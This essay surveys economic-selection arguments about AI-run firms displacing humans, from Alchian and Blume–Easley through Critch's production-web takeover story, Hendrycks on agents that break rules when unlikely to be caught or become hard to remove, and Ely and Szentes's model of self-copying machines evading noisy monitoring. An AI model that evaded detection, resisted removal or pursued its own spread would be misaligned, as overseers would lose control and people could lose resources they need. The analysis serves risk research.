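# Economic Competition and the Place of Slow Humans in an Economy Run by AI

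## Economic selection and the gap between human and machine workers

If AI systems come to do most production, trading and management, firms that rely on people will have to compete with firms that do not. Writers disagree about whether that competition would remove people from the economy, and whether people would live badly if it did.

Suppose two companies settle claims for insurers. At the staffed firm, people read each claim, query the odd ones and approve the payments. The other is an autonomous firm, meaning a company in which AI agents make the production and management decisions, whoever owns it. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems with little human direction.) The autonomous firm settles claims faster and charges less, so insurers start sending it their business. Its profits pay for more capacity, while the staffed firm has less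 to spend each year. Even if nobody wants to replace the claims handlers, the staffed firm then has to hand more decisions to machines, look for insurers who will pay extra for a human reader, or shrink.

Economic selection is the process by which firms, technologies or practices that earn and reinvest more come to make up a larger share of the economy. The idea is much older than the worry about AI, and economists have argued since the 1950s about how much it proves.

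### Survival without foresight

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) sets out to explain markets without assuming that managers have perfect foresight. A manager who cannot foresee results faces a range of possible outcomes for each choice, and these ranges overlap, so he cannot simply pick the choice that maximises profit. A firm survives by actually making a profit, which depends on how it compares with its actual rivals. Alchian pictures thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Although none of the travellers planned the route, an observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where they will be after a day.

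One of his examples closely fits the AI case. Suppose real wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital still have lower costs, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm changed how it operates. A fall in the price of machine work works the same way as a rise in wages. So managers' assurances that they do not plan to replace staff are weak evidence about what their industry will look like in ten years.

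Alchian's claim was modest, because selection can only pick the best of what somebody has tried, and luck partly determines which firms survive. Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) takes as its starting point. He argued that businesses that happen to act as informed maximisers of returns would prosper and expand, while the others would lose resources and survive only with outside support. In his view, economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit, whatever managers think they are doing. Applied to AI, Friedman's argument would let an economist predict from costs that machine-run firms will be the ones that remain if machines are cheaper.

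Sidney Winter, later a founder of evolutionary economics with Richard Nelson, doubted that step. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that his 1964 dissertation put Friedman's argument into simple formal models of an industry, and that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, reads the critique as a search for the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers at all. In a dictionary entry, *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter more bluntly called the selection argument a "crutch" for standard theory.

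*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model built by Nelson and Winter in which prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. One kind of firm is therefore the fittest under all conditions and takes over. This result may depend on the assumption of fixed prices, because if prices change as firms grow, the ranking of firms by profit may change too.

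### What Blume and Easley prove

Their 2002 model strips the problem down. Each firm has one owner and no access to outside capital. Production takes one period. At the start of each period the owner receives the firm's revenue, consumes part of it and spends the rest on inputs, so a firm can grow only out of what its owner ploughs back. Two numbers decide its fate: the return r on each unit invested, and the owner's discount factor β, a number below one that measures how much the owner values consumption next period against consumption now. The central theorem compares two firms, h and k, by multiplying the following ratio over all the periods that have passed:

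(β of k × r of k) / (β of h × r of h)

If that product shrinks towards zero, k's share of all capital goes to zero, and so does its owner's consumption. So if owners are equally patient and have the same technology, a firm that keeps earning less than the maximum profit disappears. To that extent, Blume and Easley show that Friedman was right.

Patience matters as much as profit, however. In the worked examples, owners reinvest exactly the fraction β of revenue. A firm that gets back 1.10 for every 1 invested and reinvests 94 per cent of it grows by 3.4 per cent a period. A firm that gets back 1.05 and reinvests 99 per cent grows by almost 4 per cent, so it outcompetes the first.

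The theorem also concerns the long run, which can be decades away. If an autonomous firm starts with 1 per cent of an industry's capital and grows at 10 per cent a year while everyone else grows at 5 per cent, it needs about 99 years to reach half. At 25 per cent a year it needs about 26. Growth from retained earnings alone is slow, so a rapid takeover requires outside investment, existing firms copying the new method, or a very large difference in returns.

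The one exception in this model is a firm that is the only producer of some good. It cannot disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because the price of the good would rise without limit as supply fell toward zero. Human workers would be protected in the same way for as long as buyers want something that only humans can make.

### Where selection misses the efficient outcome

Friedman's argument also needs a step from "only maximisers survive" to "the economy ends up efficient", and Blume and Easley find that this step fails. Their simplest example has two firms and two goods, x and y, which people want in fairly fixed proportions. One firm makes mostly x and the other almost entirely y. When the x-maker has reinvested too much, it produces too much x, the price of x collapses and the firm takes a loss. The y-maker profits, expands, and causes a glut of y one period later. If the goods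 are poor enough substitutes (an elasticity of substitution below roughly 0.4), these swings never die out, and if they are still poorer substitutes, the swings become chaotic. In both cases the firms maximise profit throughout, but the economy never settles on the right mix of goods.

When two wasteful firms join the market and the goods are strong enough complements, the specialists lose all their capital and only the wasteful firms remain. One of the wasteful firms makes 0.3 of x and 0.7 of y from one unit of input, while the two specialists together could make 0.3 of x and about 0.76 of y from the same unit. An entrepreneur who later enters with the x-maker's superior technology also fails, even when starting with a third of all capital. The wasteful firms probably prevail because they make a more even mixture of the goods, so price swings hurt them less. If the specialists merged and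 decided together how to divide their capital, the wasteful firms would disappear.

Outside investment does not reliably fix this. If every investor foresees prices correctly, bad firms never receive any money, so selection has no bad firms to remove. When some investors are wrong, selection acts on the investors instead, and the wrong ones may end up with the wealth. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his money into a technology that yields a fifth less than a neighbouring one. A rival whose forecasts would be right if everybody shared them ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with about 99.94 per cent of it. Enthusiastic investors could similarly sustain an autonomous firm that earns less than its competitors, and owners who like employing people could sustain a staffed one.

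Maximising profit is also not always the best way to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, show that where earnings are uncertain, a firm that maximises its expected discounted dividends is sure to fail in finite time, because it pays out so much that a run of losses eventually exhausts its reserves. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, adds that a firm with market power may act out of spite, giving up some profit to hurt its rivals more than it hurts itself, and may outlast them.

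These results show what can happen in small constructed economies, without estimating how often it does, and the swings require goods that are strong complements. They are still enough to show that a firm's survival doesn't prove it served buyers best, whichever kind of firm survives. They don't change the outcome for the staffed claims firm if the autonomous firm earns a clearly better return in every period and its owner is at least as patient, because the theorem then applies in full.

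The theorem does not cover the claims handlers, though. In Blume and Easley's model, workers own all the inputs and the surviving firms must buy from them, so selection can ruin an owner but never makes workers redundant. Autonomous firms would need far less of what workers have to sell, and what happens to those workers would then depend on factors that earlier economists had no reason to model.

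### Three conditions, for firms and for software

Selection requires that candidates differ, that their differences persist from one period to the next, and that these differences affect their success. Alchian drew the parallel to economics by matching mutation with innovation, heredity with imitation, and natural selection with positive profits.

In the claims business, variation means that some firms have a person approve every payment, some only the large ones, and some none. Retention comes from habit, contracts and earnings kept in the firm, and from rivals copying whatever seems to work. Success is profit, followed by growth. The process needs all three. If every firm had to have a person sign every claim, firms would not differ in that respect, and selection could not act on it.

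For software, the variants are successive versions of a model, along with the different instructions and tools that companies build around the same version. Retention is close to perfect because programs can be copied exactly. Alchian's firms imitate each other imperfectly and sometimes improve by accident, whereas software varies mainly because developers deliberately change it. Success means more running copies, which depends on what buyers pay for and what developers choose to build on. This differs from the success of a firm, since a model can spread through companies that lose money, and a company can thrive while replacing its model every few months. People who claim that "AI" will outcompete "humans" often fail to distinguish the success of models from the success of firms.

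### How machine workers differ

Most of the debate is about five differences between biological and digital workers. The speed gap is the difference in the time a human and an AI system need for the same decision or task. Copying may matter as much. A firm that needs another trained claims handler must find one or spend months teaching one, but it can run another copy of a program as long as it has the hardware. People also sleep, fall ill and take holidays, while software can work whenever there is power and demand.

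A person's subsistence cost is the cost of the food, land, energy and shelter needed to keep them alive. Nobody can live for long on a wage below it without other income. The running cost of a machine, which is mostly chips and electricity, can keep falling.

The reliability gap is the difference in how often a human and an AI system complete the same task without error. It is the least one-sided of the five gaps and can favour either humans or AI systems. A thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake at the same time.

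These differences affect selection only through earnings. A claims firm that decides in a second, for example, gains nothing from its speed if the insurer pays out once a week.

### Three losses

People could lose three separate things in such an economy, and arguments about one are often mistaken for arguments about another. The most visible is paid work. Displacement is the loss of a paid role to an AI system, as happens to the claims handlers when their employer shrinks. If displacement happens across the economy, the labour share (the part of total income paid for human work) falls.

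A displaced handler may still have claims on output through shares in the autonomous firm, a pension fund that holds them, land, or a payment from the state. Retired people already live this way. Conversely, someone with a job can have almost no claim on output if the wage is low enough.

Influence is separate from income. A shareholder may collect dividends from a firm whose decisions nobody understands or could reverse, and a citizen with no job or shares may still have a vote that counts. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a seizure of power, and it could occur while incomes rise.

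Each loss can also be absolute or relative, and selection by itself concerns only relative losses. Under the replicator dynamics, a rule from game theory, a type's new share equals its old share multiplied by its own success and divided by average success. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, derives this rule for traders who hold different beliefs. Those who forecast better than average gain a larger share of consumption, and the others lose share. But a group's share can fall while its income grows. If human income rises by 2 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 10 per cent, people who began with all the income will have about 2.3 per cent of it after fifty years, though their income will be 2.7 times what it was.

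In Blume and Easley's theorem, the loser's consumption falls to zero in absolute terms, but the proof assumes that total consumption has a ceiling. Whether relative decline becomes absolute therefore depends largely on what stays scarce. If autonomous firms bid up the price of land and energy faster than human incomes grow, the cost of subsistence rises too, and people can become unable to afford food and shelter even as their incomes grow. Influence is harder to assess, since people with a small share of a vast economy may live comfortably but have very little say in decisions.

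### The positions

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, expect competition to push companies to automate labour, and think that the advantages AI systems have over people could eventually displace humanity. In a formal market model of the extreme case, human consumption falls to zero. Some writers disagree, arguing that AI systems spread only where people choose to buy and deploy them, so human preferences shape which systems spread. Others expect people to keep paid work through comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if it is worse at making everything. Another group accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that people can live on what they own. Still others argue that competition operates within rules, and that laws and agreements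 between firms or states can restrain it.

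## The case that competition pushes humans out

Pessimists about an economy run by AI have to show that competition would remove people from production and management, and that people would be worse off as a result. The first claim is familiar from arguments about automation. The second requires more steps than its defenders usually spell out. The oldest version of the case does not start with labour markets.

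### What a good life costs

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes the assumption that evolution tends toward more valuable forms of life. He imagines a future population of intelligent agents, many of them human minds copied into computers, that compete for resources and multiply according to their success. Some of these agents, which he calls eudaemonic, spend part of their resources on what makes a life good, such as friendship, art, humour and play, while others put everything into growth.

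Suppose both kinds of agent earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. The eudaemonic agents spend three of those ten points on enjoyment, and the others reinvest everything. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the eudaemonic group owns about 20 per cent of the total after fifty years and about 6 per cent after a hundred. In Blume and Easley's model they would count as impatient owners, who lose out to rivals with the same technology because they reinvest less.

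Competition did, though, produce people who enjoy art and jokes. Bostrom suggests that these pleasures may have been useful in the past. Play taught skills, and wit or fine craftsmanship showed possible mates and allies that a person had a healthy brain. If future employers and partners can check an agent's abilities more easily, perhaps by testing it or reading its code, such displays would take as much effort as before but bring no advantage.

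The argument requires that some agents will give up everything else for growth and that nobody restrains them. Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could restrain them. His example establishes less than it may seem to, because the eudaemonic agents in it become poorer only relative to others. After fifty years they are 29 times richer than they were at the start, and their relative loss harms them only if something they need stays scarce.

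### Bidding for the means of life

Markets respond to people who can pay. Someone without wages or property may need food as urgently as anyone else and still add nothing to the demand for it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) calls automation-driven unemployment a slippery slope toward extinction.

In this scenario, autonomous firms first outcompete human-run institutions in finance, manufacturing and supply chain management. Other autonomous firms then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the first group. If these firms can sustain and expand an economy without any human contribution, strikes and boycotts do not hurt them. Most people then cannot bid for anything, including the conditions that keep them alive.

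People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, moderate temperatures and air free of poisons, whereas machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. An economy that expands without regard to people could push any of these conditions out of range as a side effect. Each failure may be unlikely, but many are possible. If there were twenty independent conditions, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 64 per cent.

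That calculation depends heavily on the phrase "without regard to people", which implies that the machine economy's effects would be random, like the climate of an arbitrary planet. But autonomous firms would start out in an economy with waterworks, farms, safety rules and pollution limits that people built for themselves. The pessimist has to explain how those protections would wear away.

### The production web

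Critch offers such an explanation as a story. Technology companies begin to sell management assistants, programs that read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and even settle some conflicts among employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives, while companies that hold back from using it fall behind.

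The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a group of companies that can operate without outside input. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years most of the human staff have left, with very generous retirement packages.

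These companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. A legal case is hard to bring because competition law in the story focuses on harm to consumers, who have never had so many cheap goods. Even the companies' board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them.

Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing aims that conflict with human survival. By then people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too widespread and well defended for anyone to shut down. The companies no longer need to placate anybody, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't, dwindle until nobody can survive.

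In this scenario, people suffer the three losses in an unusual order. They lose their work first, but are well compensated. They lose influence next, while living standards are still rising. Their claims on output fail only near the end, when it is too late to use them. Anyone watching only for poverty would see no warning for most of that time.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the business and boom, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. The fastest version involves decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and carry them out through automated contracts. Early in the second year, three of them start covering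 the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if materials never ran short.

Critch varies the details to show how little they matter. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where the leader may change and one walker may wander off, but the group still arrives. Likewise, when one company slows down to keep people involved, a faster one picks up its customers. Shutting down or reforming a single company would therefore not be enough. Besides technical work on individual AI systems, Critch wants to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

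In every version of the story, the companies' real objectives are large networks of trained parameters that nobody can read, and the companies expand until vital resources run out. Variations such as swapping managers for engineers don't test either of these important premises. The story shows how rising prosperity could hide a loss of control, but it gives little reason to expect that the companies would end up with the wrong objectives.

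### Selection among the machines

Dan Hendrycks tries to supply that reason in a 2023 paper. Software meets the three conditions for selection, and he argues that selection will favour AI systems that replace people and serve themselves. A system is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that increase its own spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has a conscious motive.

Imagine two companies that use AI agents to run their marketing. The first tells its agent never to break the law, and the second tells its agent to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If breaking a rule earns 100,000 and the authorities catch one offender in twenty, the fine has to exceed 2 million before breaking the rule loses money on average. If enforcement is weak, the second agent earns more, and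 its company grows or other companies copy its approach.

Systems that are hard to remove also have an advantage. A company may keep a program that is connected to its payroll, suppliers and customer records even after a better one appears, though it would quickly drop one that was easy to replace. Over time, the programs still in use will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove, even if nobody designed them that way.

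Evolution has produced plenty of cooperation too, so one might hope that it would produce AI systems that treat people well. The usual biological mechanisms offer little comfort. Reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects a return, lasts only while people have something to offer that AI systems cannot get more cheaply from each other. Kin selection follows Hamilton's rule, under which evolution favours helping a relative when

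r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. A person and a program share no ancestry, so r is zero and no benefit to the person is ever large enough. Competition between groups could favour teams of AI systems that cooperate well among themselves, but the winning teams need not include any people.

Replacing people and serving oneself are separate traits, however, and the argument that AI systems will replace people is much stronger. They will do so if they do the same work for less, so even a completely obedient system could put every claims handler out of work. Whether AI systems also come to serve themselves depends on what developers build, what buyers reward and what the authorities punish, and critics of the evolutionary analogy stress that people make those choices.

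### An economy that needed people

Earlier waves of automation eventually left most people better off, so anyone who expects the opposite this time has to explain what has changed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy has so far depended on people as both workers and consumers. Consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of US GDP, and payments to workers have taken about 60 per cent for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted to earn money, and she can pay for it because she also does work that somebody wants.

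People steer the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or give to charity. Kulveit and colleagues think these acts matter less than the economy's dependence on people as workers and customers. As long as a firm needs both, it has to offer its workers something and make things its customers want, even if its managers care about neither group. It is easy to mistake this pressure for a natural property of markets because no economy has ever run without people.

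Past machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic. A calculator can divide two numbers, but somebody still has to know which numbers to divide and why. AI systems may come to do both. If they can replace nearly all human thinking at work, displaced workers can't move up to more demanding jobs. The money firms used to pay in wages then goes elsewhere, and households lose much of the spending power that made firms cater to them.

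Employers have reasons to switch to AI besides its speed and the ease of copying it. Human employment is subject to minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while few comparable rules apply to AI systems. Expecting the switch can also make it more attractive. A student who thinks software will soon read medical scans may decide against years of training in radiology, and a hospital may stop paying for the training. Human radiologists then become scarcer, and perhaps worse, before the software is ready.

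Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments, state transfers or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Eventually almost all activity may go toward things that serve no human purpose, such as vast calculations that nobody can understand. The researchers count this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. People who care mainly about comfort and security may disagree.

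Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues fear that land, energy and raw materials could become more expensive, and that suppliers could stop serving human customers as their share of the market shrinks, starting with goods that need a lot of physical resources. Entertainment might stay cheap while housing and food became scarce. Financial markets could become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or regulate. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live off systems they neither understand nor influence.

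In a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, higher wages in the first stage of automation might reassure people but would be very weak evidence about wages in the last stage.

Their account is more persuasive about workers than about consumers. Firms might stop needing human labour but still want people's money. Supermarkets compete for the custom of a retired couple who live on dividends, even though neither of them works. Human demand would collapse only if people lost their income from property and government transfers as well as their wages. Paul Christiano's objection about shareholders starts from this gap in the argument. On transfers, Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state funded by taxes on AI firms has less reason to look after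 its citizens.

### From outcompeted to worse off

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. In their outline of gradual disempowerment, people hand over important decisions, then lose meaningful control, then lose any realistic way of getting it back. They note that handing over decisions does not by itself produce the later stages, because people might keep the right to overrule the machines, the ability to replace them and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

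The pessimistic case about competition requires more steps, and its defenders have argued for some of them much more fully than others.

| Step | Main support | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that rely on people lose business to firms that do not | Lower costs, faster decisions, easy copying | Argued, provided AI does the work well enough |
| People lose paid work across the economy | AI could replace nearly all cognitive labour | Partly argued; assumes that no large area of human work remains |
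| People lose their claims on output | Wages are the main income of most households | Largely assumed; Kulveit and colleagues allow that investments or transfers could replace wages |
| People lose influence over what firms do | Strikes lose their force, and decisions become too fast and complex to follow | Argued; assumes that people cannot use trustworthy AI to supervise other AI |
| Firms pursue aims that conflict with human needs | Unreadable objectives; selection for self-serving systems | Assumed in the production web; argued by Hendrycks |
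| The economy uses up, or prices people out of, what they need to live | Human needs are narrow and differ from those of machines | Argued as a possibility; assumes that nobody protects a share for people |
| Nobody can reverse the process | People depend on the firms, whose facilities are well defended | Mostly assumed |

If each of the seven steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 21 per cent chance. At 95 per cent a step, the chance is about 70 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. But these calculations cover only one route, and others are shorter. Relative disempowerment, for example, does not require a shortage of food or land.

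The steps about claims and scarce resources have to be judged together, because owning shares protects people only if the income from them keeps up with the price of necessities. A person whose income doubles while the price of land rises tenfold can buy a fifth as much land as before. The harsher predictions depend more on how quickly machines would run into limits on land, energy or water than on the labour market, but neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate this.

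The case for extinction is even harder to make. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because human populations live in many places under different conditions, some might adapt even to a global disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Critch's production web scenario ends with a loss of oxygen, which would affect every population, but Critch names no industrial process that would use it up.

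### Whether people would stand by

A more basic complaint is that the people in these scenarios hardly do anything. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (August 2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave the social mechanisms badly under-specified. One of his two main examples is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he thinks borrows only superficially from social theory and treats technology as the force that drives everything else. In his reading, its feedback loops always make matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

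Jedlička thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect to lose their jobs might organise, demand bans or form political coalitions years before machines can replace them. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, as distinct from a technological singularity. He also draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new weapon to an open door. Inventors open it, but other people still decide whether to walk through.

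Kulveit and colleagues' paper predates this critique but answers part of it. They consider the objection that governments, culture and markets will keep one another in check, and reply that influence between them can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Attempts to correct a problem can also move it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI firms and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their incomes but become dependent on the government, which gains economic leverage over them. Because companies, states and individuals all have reasons to adopt AI at the same time, there may be no unaffected institution left to lead the resistance.

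Jedlička overstates his case when he says the paper does not account for forces that would slow the process. It discusses strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and gives reasons why each could weaken. Those reasons show that resistance could fail, but the paper says little about when people would resist or how strongly. The timing matters because workers have the most leverage while firms still need them, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. In the production web, cheap goods and generous retirement packages keep people content during those years. Jedlička's point about expectations suggests that people might act earlier, and a useful gradual scenario would have to cover what happens if they do.

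Jedlička claims only that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow. His critique doesn't show that things would turn out well, since unrest might lead a government to slow automation or to buy automated policing.

### Those who welcome it

Some people accept the prediction and welcome it. The British philosopher Nick Land, who became known in the 1990s for an extreme form of what later writers called accelerationism, treats capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process that is escaping human control. He sees no reason to hold it back for humans' sake. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said more gently that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and that he finds beauty in being a small part of a universe that grows more complex. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued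 in a debate with Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free.

These views combine a forecast with a value judgement, and evidence for the forecast doesn't support the judgement. Selection favours whatever spreads, which can be wasteful even for the winners. Forest trees put much of their energy into growing tall trunks because their neighbours do, though they would all get the same light if they all stayed short. AI systems in a similar contest might put most of their resources into outdoing each other. Even someone who hopes for machine successors has little reason to hurry, since a mistake could spoil the whole future and a short delay would lose only a tiny part of it.

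Bostrom's objection goes further, because he doubts that the winners would have any welfare. In one of his scenarios, digital minds find it cheaper to buy abilities such as arithmetic, language and planning from separate services than to maintain their own. At each stage the minds that outsource more do better, until nothing is left that resembles a whole person. The resulting society is technologically advanced and full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, but Bostrom describes it as, in a sense, uninhabited, because it contains no being whose welfare matters morally.

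He doesn't claim to know that this would happen. Efficient minds might need something like the unity of a human mind, and nobody knows which kinds of organisation produce consciousness. If the successors had rich and happy lives, Page and Schmidhuber would have a much better case, although the people being replaced could still object. But competition doesn't ensure such lives, because a firm buying a bookkeeping program has no reason to pay extra for one that enjoys its work unless the enjoyment makes the books more accurate.

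## A market model in which human consumption falls to zero

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market, whereas Critch's production web is a story and Hendrycks reasons by analogy with biology. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers can see perfectly what a machine's software will do, the only outcome that can last is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Jeffrey Ely is an economist at Northwestern University, and Balázs Szentes works at the University of Hong Kong and the London School of Economics. Their paper has circulated in draft since 2023, and Szentes's publication list on LSE Research Online (*Szentes, Balázs*) showed no journal version in March 2026.

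The conclusion is surprising because it conflicts with the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics, a central result in economics. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) states the theorem this way: every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are complete and people always want a little more of something. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand while everyone does the best they can for themselves. It is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Markets are complete when everything that matters to people's welfare has a price.

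The theorem doesn't assume that anyone is kind, so it seems to offer some protection even against badly designed machines, as long as somebody has to buy them. It doesn't guarantee fairness, since an economy can be efficient even if one person owns everything. However, an economy that could feed people but feeds nobody is inefficient.

### Hardware, electricity and goods

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people enjoy. People own the firms and all the electricity, of which there is always one unit. There are no workers. Firms use hardware and electricity to produce output, which can become either consumption goods or new hardware, one for one. Hardware lasts a single period, so the economy has to replace it before anyone can consume. If H is the amount of hardware and F(H, 1) is the output it produces with all the electricity,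 then

consumption = F(H, 1) − H

With too little hardware, electricity is poorly used, and with too much, replacing the hardware takes up output that people could have consumed. Suppose, for illustration, that output is 4H/(1 + H), where H is the amount of hardware. Consumption is highest when H is 1. Output is then 2, of which one unit replaces the hardware and one is left for people. When H is 3, output is also 3, and all of it goes into replacing hardware, leaving nothing for people.

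A machine in the model is a unit of hardware plus a program with a single setting, h, which is the number of copies the machine makes of itself before it makes any consumption goods. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself, and the rest of its output is consumption goods. One with h = 1.5 makes one and a half copies first. Every copy has the same setting as the original. Owners can't rewrite a machine's program, but they choose how much electricity to give it and can unplug it. Ely and Szentes regard this control as a best case for humans.

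The economy is evolutionarily stable if a few slightly different newcomers cannot overturn it. Standard machines exactly replace themselves in equilibrium, so a rare variant spreads if it leaves more than one descendant per generation.

### What buyers can see

The outcome then depends on transparency, meaning how well buyers can tell what an AI system will do before they buy or deploy it. With full transparency, each program can have its own price. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. In the numerical example, a standard machine uses one unit of electricity, which costs as much as one unit of goods. If the owner of an h = 1.5 machine gave it that much electricity, he would get half a unit of goods to sell and some worthless copies. He would lose money by running it, so he leaves it unplugged and it has no descendants. Even at h = 1.01, he would get only 0.99 units of goods to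 sell, which is less than the electricity costs.

Ely and Szentes prove only that such protective prices exist. Transparency works only if a machine's price reflects its program, which buyers can read. If every machine sold for the same price as a unit of goods, whatever its program, owners would be willing to run the h = 1.5 machine and it would spread, even though everyone could read its code.

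Without any transparency, all machines must sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. A machine with h = 1.5 then has about 58 descendants after ten generations, while a standard machine has one. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but any machine with h above 1 can overturn it.

The other equilibrium has no consumption. In the example, three units of hardware share the electricity, and each makes exactly one copy of itself and nothing else. This state is stable because a newcomer programmed to copy itself less would make some goods but gradually die out, and one programmed to copy itself more would have no advantage, since there is no spare output. People own the entire supply of electricity, but it is worth nothing in this state, so they can't buy anything.

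Ely and Szentes consider an intermediate case the most realistic. Buyers can't predict a machine's behaviour from its code, but they can see roughly how many copies the seller's machine has made. According to the main theorem, if there is any noise in what buyers see, the only stable state is the one with no consumption. Even very accurate readings therefore don't work nearly as well as full transparency.

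### How a small variant gets through

Suppose each reading equals the true number of copies plus a random error between −a and a. Standard machines make one copy, so their readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers treat any reading in that range as normal. A variant that makes h copies, with h above 1, passes if its error is no larger than 1 + a − h. This happens with probability G(1 + a − h), where G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less.

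Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the variant, which is that people destroy all its copies whenever the reading is too high. On average it still leaves at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

descendants per generation, and it spreads if this number exceeds 1.

At h = 1 the expression equals 1. Raising h slightly produces more copies but also makes detection more likely. The net effect is the slope of the expression at h = 1, which is 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of errors at their upper limit. If the density falls steadily to zero at that limit, the slope is 1, and the gain from extra copies outweighs the added risk of detection for any small enough increase in h, however narrow the range of errors is.

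If the noise is triangular, with a density that peaks at zero and falls in a straight line to zero at −a and a, the chance of detection is (h − 1)² / (2a²). With a = 0.1 and h = 1.01, this is 0.5 per cent. The variant then leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, descendants per generation, and its number relative to standard machines doubles in about 140 generations. At h = 1.05, people catch the variant one time in eight, and it leaves only 0.92 descendants per generation.

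Better monitoring slows the spread of variants. With triangular noise, the most successful variant gains roughly a²/2 per generation, so readings that are ten times as accurate make it spread a hundred times more slowly. With a = 0.01, doubling takes about 14,000 generations, which would be 38 years if a generation of machines lasted a day and longer than recorded history if it lasted a year. Ely and Szentes don't specify how long a generation lasts, and the theorem concerns only what can last forever. Variants would spread faster if people failed to destroy some of the machines they caught.

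### Noise with a hard edge

The proof requires the density of errors to fall continuously to zero at the ends of their range. Uniform noise, where every error between −a and a is equally likely, violates this assumption because its density drops abruptly to zero at −a and a. With a = 0.1, uniform noise raises the chance of detecting a variant with h = 1.01 from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

| Copies made (h) | Chance of detection, triangular noise | Descendants, triangular noise | Chance of detection, uniform noise | Descendants, uniform noise |
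|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 | 2.5% | 0.980 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.918 |
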